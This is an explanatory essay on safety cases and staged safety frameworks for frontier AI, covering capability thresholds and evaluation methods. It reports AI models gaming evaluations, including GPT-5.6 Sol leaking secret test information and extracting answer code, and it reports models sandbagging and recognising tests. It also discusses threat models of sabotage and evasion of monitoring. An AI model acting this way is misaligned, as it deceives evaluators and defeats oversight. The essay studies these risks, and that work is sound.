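# Safety cases and staged safety frameworks for frontier AI while alignment is unsolved

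## What safety cases and staged safety frameworks are

A safety case is a step-by-step argument that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose, together with the evidence for each step. A staged safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out in advance the stricter safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Safety cases come from older industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, while the first staged framework dates from September 2023. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, now use both when deciding whether to train, use or release a model. They need these methods because nobody can yet check directly whether a model has the goals its developer intended.

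### Alignment, and why it matters that it is unsolved

Alignment means that a model has the goals and behaviour its developer intended. Developers train a model rather than writing its goals in line by line. Training strengthens whatever outputs score well, and developers cannot fully predict how the resulting system will behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research for governments, describes two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what the developer wanted. In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and the systems became more persuasive to the raters without getting more answers right. In other cases, the model learns the wrong behaviour from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they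 moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

The coin experiment is a toy example, but it shows why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of a model's goals. Throughout training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" led to the same actions, so nobody watching those levels could have told the two goals apart. Large language models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues, who call alignment "an open scientific problem", report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. No accepted method shows that a capable model has the intended goals, even if it behaves well nearly all the time.

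So developers can instead argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, whatever its goals, or that safeguards such as monitoring and access limits would stop it. Beyond that, they weigh indirect evidence about the model's goals and make a judgement.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about. It also claims that severe misalignment throughout a model that it has failed to detect is "very unlikely". It bases this last claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes it deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each of these four lines of evidence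 alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are fairly independent, so that one mistaken assumption would not undermine them all. They may well be, but that is a judgement unsupported by any measurement.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the usual starting point for AI, divides a safety case into four parts. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. The objective defines what "safe enough" means. The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims that would together establish it, and the evidence supports those claims. The table compares a safety case that a fairground operator might write for a new ride with the paper's example for an AI model.

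| Part | A fairground ride | An AI model, in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This ride, on level ground, for riders above a set height, in light wind | A model open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff; a new case is due once the model has improved by more than a set margin |
| Objective | A chance of serious injury below a figure the local council sets | A chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
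| Argument | The frame bears the load, the restraints hold, and the attendant can stop the ride in time | The model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of certain dangerous capabilities |
| Evidence | Load tests, inspection records, timed stopping drills | Capability tests, reports from outside testers who attacked the model, expert views on which capabilities are dangerous, forecasts of later improvement |

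A safety case differs from an ordinary safety report in two ways. First, the developer bears the burden of proof, so the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Second, the conclusion has to be about outcomes. A fairground operator who proves that every bolt went through the approved inspection must still explain why a ride that passes it will not throw anyone off. Similarly, a developer who has run the best available tests must explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable.

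It is hard to see how the evidence listed under the AI column's objective could ever establish a figure as low as one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration, and they expect early safety cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below a described level of capability. That level is a proxy for risk, and its usefulness depends on whether it is set appropriately.

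Safety cases were in use decades before they were applied to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. The event that did most to establish them in British law was the explosion and fire that destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Until then, operators only had to comply with a rigid set of rules, which inspectors enforced on all installations alike (*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulation should require each operator to submit a safety case for every one of its installations (reproduced in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor, 2018).

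Regulations in 1992 put this into force, requiring operators to identify the hazards on their platforms and show that they had reduced the risk from major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) concluded fairly confidently that the regulations were working. It found that managers generally supported safety cases, workers felt safer, and there were signs of a substantial fall in risk, at an estimated cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. These findings should be discounted slightly because the regulator was assessing its own regulations and took its risk data from a limited number of the operators' own safety cases.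 It was also hard to separate the effect of the regulations from that of the shock of the Piper Alpha fire. Of 21 companies that outside researchers surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly shaped how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve gave the main credit to the Cullen report.

Rail operators, the armed forces, hospitals and makers of self-driving cars have since adopted the method. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Safety cases can also end up rubber-stamping decisions already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety." This danger became notorious in Britain after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft despite its safety case.

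Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers risk repeating this by adopting the term "safety case" without much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many. They argue that AI developers tend to start the safety case when the model is finished, and to call the model safe because their own tests found nothing alarming. Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release, so the disagreement is less about the definition of a safety case than about how people have applied it so far.

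### Staged safety frameworks

A staged safety framework is structured like a river town's flood plan. The town closes the riverside road if the water reaches three metres and evacuates people if it reaches four. The council agrees on those levels in a dry month, when no one is arguing about the cost of a particular evacuation.

An AI framework ties actions to a model's capabilities, as a flood plan ties them to the water level. Bengio and colleagues call the basic unit an "if-then commitment" and give an example: if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model, and monitor that use in real time. The "if" half is a capability threshold. This threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who might do what with the model and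 how that would lead to serious harm. Anyone can read a depth gauge, but finding out what a model can do takes a great deal of work, and the answer is often disputed.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed staged safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. It also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

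That same month, governments brought a practice of three companies closer to an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. The governments at the summit considered misaligned models as well as malicious users. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they acknowledged that a model might become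 able to "evade human oversight", for instance by deception or by copying itself.

The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, but some signatories did write frameworks. The number of companies with one more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also lists 12: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories by then, so ten months after the deadline, about three in five of the companies that had promised a framework had one that METR recognised.

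All twelve frameworks included some safeguards for deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, so the if-then form is usual but not universal. Nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Anthropic was among the eight, but it dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credits the leading companies with fuller frameworks than before. It adds that these frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

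### How the two fit together

A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. Capability thresholds connect the two. While a model is clearly below a threshold, the developer can simply argue that it lacks the dangerous capability. Once the model reaches the threshold, the developer must instead argue that the safeguards are good enough or that the model will not use the capability. Bengio and colleagues find that frameworks commonly follow this order, with developers first testing capabilities, then adding safeguards, and then producing either a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk.

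The duty to apply stricter safeguards can arise before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. In 2025 several developers announced that they could no longer rule out that further testing would put a new model over a threshold, and they applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic's policy once made this connection explicit. Williams and Freund explain that, under the version in force until February 2026, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for requirements the policy might later impose. They judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible", and published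 reviews from inside the company and from METR alongside their argument. Anthropic has since dropped the commitment to write an affirmative case and now issues risk reports every three to six months.

A framework rests on the assumption, often unstated, that a model below the thresholds is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues point out that a proper safety case has to defend this assumption by explaining why following the framework keeps risk acceptable, as well as showing that the company followed it. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore a separate question from whether its risk is acceptable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold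 for automating AI research.

People who follow this work disagree about its value. Buhl and colleagues consider it a workable way to manage risk for now, as long as decision-makers do not rely on early safety cases more than the methods justify. Others think the companies' promises will be useful only if law enforces them. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said, in remarks carried by Tech Monitor, that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Critics in the tradition of Feakins and colleagues worry that a well-organised document can persuade both its readers and its writers of more than the evidence supports. The harshest critics say the frameworks are a tool of the companies that wrote them, which set their own thresholds and so have a motive to underestimate risks to stay below them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also lists this conflict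 of interest among the difficulties.

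## Choosing the thresholds

Most capability thresholds are a sentence or two in a company's policy. To write one, the company has to decide who might cause a disaster with a model's help, what stops them now, and how much help would remove that obstacle. It also has to decide how much risk is too much, but companies disclose very little about that decision in their published policies.

### From a feared harm to a threshold

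Choosing thresholds begins with a list of threat models. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to build this list. It is a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other large developers belong. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask how a model could help cause it. They can also start from a model's capabilities and ask how someone might misuse them. They add detail using forecasts, expert surveys and tabletop exercises.

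This can produce more threat models than a company could track, so the company needs a way to filter them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk gets a threshold only if the path to harm is plausible, testers can measure the relevant ability, the harm would be severe and either immediate or irreversible, and nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021. Most of these criteria are sensible, but the measurability requirement is more awkward, because a risk is just as large when nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI puts some of the risks that don't meet the criteria into "research categories", which include a model's ability to underperform deliberately in tests, to undermine its safeguards, and to copy itself and resist shutdown. The framework lists possible responses to each, but several of the abilities that would matter most in a misaligned model have no threshold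 of their own.

For each threat model that survives, the company looks for the barrier that stops people from causing the harm today. OpenAI points out in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with AI laws, that would-be nuclear terrorists lack fissile material and specialised equipment as well as classified knowledge. A model that explained bomb physics would leave much of that barrier in place. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats scarce expertise, held by perhaps a few hundred specialists, as the main barrier to a new biological weapon, and a model might supply that expertise.

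The company then describes the level of ability at which the barrier falls. A usable description covers the people helped, the task, and a point of comparison. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices with a basic technical background create known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The date matters a great deal because almost any new model is a small step up from last month's AI models.

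Companies run their full tests only at intervals, so a model could pass a threshold between rounds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore adds "alert thresholds", which should go off early enough that no model reaches a critical level before the next assessment. The margin needed depends on how fast models are improving, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company dropped that figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

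Developers may have little warning before they conclude that a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level.

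Matteo Pistillo proposed in 2025 that companies standardise their warning capabilities, the lesser abilities that a model would show on the way to a dangerous one. Each company currently sets its own, so when one company's model reaches a warning capability, the others learn little from it. With a shared list, the same event would warn every company, and a company that changed its warning capabilities would have to do so openly. The proposal depends on abilities appearing in a fairly predictable order, but models often manage hard tasks while still failing easier ones.

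### A more systematic way to find the hazards

A list of threat models can include only the threats its writers thought of. Safety engineers have more methodical ways to find hazards, including STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the system states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information flows back. For each control action, the analyst asks what happens if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it should not be taken, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each of those failures could happen.

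Suppose a company's AI agents write much of the code that trains its next model. An informal list might cover this with a single entry, "the model sabotages its successor". An STPA diagram would show an agent proposing a change, an automated monitor scoring it, and an engineer who can block it. The engineer's block alone can fail in several ways. The engineer may never see a harmful change because the monitor scored it as safe, or may block it an hour after the code has run. Even if the model isn't scheming, the engineer may have 400 changes to review in a morning and approve them all without checking them properly.

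The analysis also makes the threshold more specific. The company now needs to know whether a model can write a harmful change that gets past this monitor and this engineer. Testers can try this directly, which is much easier than testing whether a model is "capable of sabotage".

STPA does not supply probabilities, and it works best on a system with a definite structure. A company can draw the chain of control over its own agents but would struggle to draw one for everything the general public might do with a chatbot.

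### Capability, risk or computing power

A threshold could limit risk directly instead of describing a capability, as the one-in-ten-million objective sketched by Buhl and colleagues does. Risk is what people care about, but it is hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers can draw on records of how often components fail, whereas AI developers, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, rely mostly on expert judgement. OpenAI has specified that it is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but not what probability of such harm it would accept.

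The other extreme is a threshold on the computing power used to train a model. A company knows this figure before training starts, and an outsider can check it without arguing about what the model can do, which is partly why lawmakers have used it. But computing power is an input, and the amount needed to train a dangerous model keeps changing. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. A fixed threshold would miss a small model that is dangerous because of better algorithms, and would cover some large models that are less capable.

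Computing power works better as a cue to start testing. From October 2024, Anthropic called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold rise in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements made after the main training.

Capability sits between the two. Testers can examine it before release, and a threat model connects it to a harm. That probably explains why most companies chose it, and why METR lists capability thresholds among the common elements of the companies' frameworks. But capability thresholds don't account for how many people want to cause harm, how well society can defend itself, or whether the model is inclined to do damage on its own. So once a model crosses a capability threshold, companies still need to judge how much risk is tolerable after safeguards are applied. The Frontier Model Forum calls this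 limit an acceptable deployment threshold.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a government will tolerate 100 extra expected deaths a year from people who use AI to make a known biological agent. Across the world, 1,000 people have the wish and the basic training, and in any year one in a hundred of them tries, which makes ten attempts. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. The extra harm is then:

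extra deaths per year = people × attempts per person per year × rise in success rate × deaths per success

100 = 1,000 × 0.01 × rise × 1,000

The tolerable rise is 0.01, or one percentage point. A model crosses the threshold if it would raise the success rate from 1% to more than 2%.

Testers cannot measure that directly. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 1% rate would take about 2,300 volunteers with the model and 2,300 without it, even if there were a safe way to let them attempt the whole task. So the company has to translate the figure into a description, perhaps "can guide a science graduate through the step at which most attempts fail". That translation adds another guess to those in the formula.

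| Invented inputs | Attempts a year | Deaths per success | Tolerable rise in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1,000 | 1 percentage point |
| Ten times as many people | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 points |
| Each person tries a tenth as often | 1 | 1,000 | 10 points |
| Ten times as many people, attacks ten times as deadly | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 points |
| Each person tries a tenth as often, attacks a tenth as deadly | 1 | 100 | No limit: even certain success stays within the tolerance |

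Tenfold errors in two of the inputs move the threshold from one that almost any useful model would cross to one that no model could. Probably no one knows the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If models doubled the number of attempts and the success rate stayed at 1%, the ten extra attempts would use up the whole tolerance.

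The calculation is still worth doing, because a company can also use it to work out how many expected deaths a given threshold allows. With the starting inputs, a company that sets its threshold at a ten-point rise has accepted, intentionally or not, up to about 1,000 expected deaths a year from models that stay below it.

### What three companies have chosen

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" for severe harm, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

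| Area | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | *Known weapons:* significant help to people with, say, a science degree in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *New weapons:* stands in for a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | *High:* meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. *Critical:* lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | *Critical and tracked:* could enable people with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of attack. Also covers radiological and nuclear weapons |
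| Cyberattack | None | *High:* automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. *Critical:* does so for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | *Critical:* help with attacks that cause severe harm |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically | *High:* like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | *Critical:* substantially accelerates or automates AI development |
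| Misaligned models | A heavily relied-on model with wide access to sensitive assets could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Research categories only | *Tracked:* stealth and awareness of its situation such that it might significantly undermine human control |
| Manipulation | None | None | *Critical:* manipulation that could cause large-scale harm |

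OpenAI's levels may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework because its upcoming models required a broader approach, though it still used the 2025 wording to assess Astra. Its legal-compliance document already goes further on misalignment, with three tiers for loss of control. The highest tier is a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes most of this as exploratory.

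As the table shows, Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, the one area in which OpenAI has placed a model at its highest level. Anthropic says that its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with others elsewhere. Its threshold for misaligned models depends partly on how people use them, so a company could cross it without training anything, by giving an existing model more access and checking its work less.

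### "Double the rate of progress"

Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration comes closer to a number than any of its other thresholds. The test requires Anthropic to see or expect AI progress at double the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. The doubled rate must also exceed the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

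"Double the rate" means two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and algorithms use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. Progress at double the rate is therefore an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

This is a demanding standard. If computing power still grew only threefold in the year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach an 81-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires even faster progress, at five times the 2024 pace for several months. With the same ninefold baseline, a full year at that pace would produce a gain of about 59,000-fold (nine to the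 fifth power).

In July 2026 Anthropic addressed a case that its earlier wording had left unclear, in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress run out and the overall pace stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The reasoning is coherent, but it means that models could be doing most of a company's research, with nobody able to check it properly, without meeting this part of the test. The threshold for misaligned models would have to cover that danger.

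### Vague words and moving lines

Much of the wording in these policies is imprecise. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the company never explains the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in that word, so outsiders cannot tell where one ends and the other begins. The reviewer calls the level for stealth "notably vague" and considers it arguably the most important tracked level to get right. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that OpenAI's framework contains almost nothing about the tests that would decide whether a model has reached a level.

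Astra shows how much this leaves to a company's judgment. OpenAI's Critical level refers to flaws of all severities in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's published evidence consisted of benchmark results and working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI read the threshold cautiously and decided that this was enough to meet it, but a company in more of a hurry could have decided that two systems are not "many".

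Companies reply that they cannot write the tests years ahead. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, saying that they might miss new dangers or be triggered by models well below the real threshold. Making a threshold more precise has not kept it stable. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". These problems are a good reason not to fix the tests in advance, but a weaker reason to leave words like "significantly" undefined, because a company could publish examples of hypothetical models that fall on each side of the threshold.

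Companies also remove thresholds. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It left persuasion to its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that much of the response has to come from society but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Google DeepMind still has a critical level for manipulation, so a company can at least define one.

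Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own because it decided that this ability, at the level it first described, did not require stricter safeguards. Its 2025 policy also had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of entry-level AI researchers. The current threshold requires either a model that could replace the whole research staff or a dramatic acceleration in AI research.

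Not every such change is a retreat. The entry-level threshold was mainly meant to guard against a model quietly sabotaging the company from inside, and the newer threshold for misaligned models addresses that danger more directly. Google DeepMind has moved the other way by adding lower levels. Still, a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it has an interest in the result, and readers have only the company's own explanation for the change.

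### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

None of the three policies gives a number for tolerable risk. Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable if it is below every level, since it should then lack the abilities needed for serious harm. A model above a misuse level is acceptable if the company judges that safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level", which is circular as a definition. That judgement involves "balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI's standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

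The worked example lends some support to the defence that any number would be false precision, but a threshold implies a tolerance for risk whether or not anyone writes it down. Publishing a rough figure with its assumptions would let outsiders argue about the number of attackers or the value of a life, which they can hardly do with a word like "sufficiently".

The baseline matters as much as the number. A company can measure risk against a fixed year, or measure marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what others already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while careless ones carry on, and that marginal comparison can lead to "risk creep". In the invented example, suppose five models in turn each raise the success rate by 0.9 points over the one before. Each stays under the one-point limit, but together they add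 450 expected deaths a year, against a tolerance of 100.

Companies that accept such risks do so on behalf of people who had no say, and they largely concede this. The Frontier Model Forum writes that deciding on acceptable trade-offs requires public discussion and appropriate governance, and Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge which safety arguments are adequate. For now, companies can fairly answer that somebody has to set a level and that few governments have offered one. Where the law does set a threshold, it is much lower than the one OpenAI chose for itself. OpenAI's own framework concerns harm to thousands of people, while the document it wrote to satisfy regulators covers any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

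## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

A company can rarely let a model attempt the harmful act itself, so it sets safer tasks and infers from the results whether the model has reached a threshold. This has become harder as models have improved. In June 2026 METR could not estimate, even to within a factor of 20, how long a task one of OpenAI's models could complete. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research, a day after publishing its view that its newest model had not met it.

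### From a threat to a decision

Testers begin by choosing tasks that stand in for the threat. To test whether a model could help someone release a pathogen, for example, they can have volunteers use it to carry out a harmless procedure that takes similar skills. For threats in which a model acts on its own, testers usually use software tasks. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used such tasks to judge whether the model was capable enough to pose any of the three main threats METR considers.

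The testers then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model that refuses a task, misreads the instructions or lacks a tool gets the same mark as one that cannot do the task. So testers get round refusals where they can, supply tools, and allow plenty of time and repeated attempts. The developer's help matters too. For the June test, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual restrictions, and a guide to running it in OpenAI's own coding setup.

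Testers also need something to compare a score with. In biology, they can compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only the internet. They can also compare a new model with an older one that has been in public use without disaster. METR compares models with people. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of four hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model may need only ten minutes.

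The next step is to add a margin for ability that the tests missed. Part of this margin covers statistical uncertainty. If a model fails a task in all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who can recognise a success and tries 20 times would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The margin also has to cover the better instructions and tools that users will discover after release, for which there is no formula.

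Finally, someone has to decide from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. The decision often depends on whether the company set out to show that the model has the ability or that it lacks it, because the two require different tests.

### Ruling an ability out, and showing that it is there

One threshold might be that a model could guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon. An easy test would be a written exam on standard laboratory methods. If a model fails the exam after a serious effort to elicit its best performance, it almost certainly cannot guide anyone through making the weapon. Passing does not show that the model has reached the threshold, because it may still be unable to help the graduate work out why an experiment failed.

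Hard, realistic tests are good for showing that a model has a dangerous ability, and easy tests are good for ruling it out. In a hard test, graduates might use the model to complete a harmless procedure about as difficult as the dangerous one. If they succeed far more often than graduates without the model, that is strong evidence that the model has the ability. If they don't, the model may lack the ability, or the graduates may have asked it the wrong questions.

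While models were weak, companies only needed to show that a model was far from the thresholds, which was easy. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold.

Once a model passes the easy tests, a company can no longer use them to show that the model is below the threshold, but passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The company can pay for realistic trials, which are slow, or apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as several developers did in 2025. Outsiders learn little from that precaution about what the model can do.

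### How tests fail

Testers call a test saturated when models complete nearly all of it, so that it can no longer rank them. The signs are scores bunched near the top and estimates whose upper limits are far above the central figure. With METR's older set of tasks, the upper limit for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. That cut the ratio to 2.3, but METR still considered the range very wide. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to measure how long people take to complete them.

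According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability were saturated by August 2026, and the company kept its "low" rating for the risk from automated research with noticeably less conviction. A saturated test can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, but it also doesn't show that the model can do a researcher's job, because that job includes deciding which problems are worth the time.

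Weak elicitation is hard to spot, because a low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. It is often discovered only later, when someone gets much better results from the same model. Testers can look for it earlier by increasing their effort in steps. If a model scores 20% with one attempt at each task, 35% with ten and 50% with a hundred, they haven't found its limit, and a safety argument based on the 20% is unsound. If the score stays flat, the argument is stronger, but only for the elicitation methods they tried.

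Models can also recognise that they are being tested and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers look for signs of this in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Forkast, a trade news site, describes a sandbagging test that the evaluation group Apollo ran on GPT-5.6. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that guesses wrongly may still change its behaviour, and its score then reflects the guess as well as its ability.

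Cheating is the most visible of these problems, and in June it spoiled METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The model that METR could not measure

METR gave Sol its usual software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

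| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as equal to working out the answer. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

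It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Inferring Sol's limits from its similarity to other models is reasonable, but the same method would work badly for the first model to break sharply from the trend, and catching such a model is one of the most important uses of a threshold.

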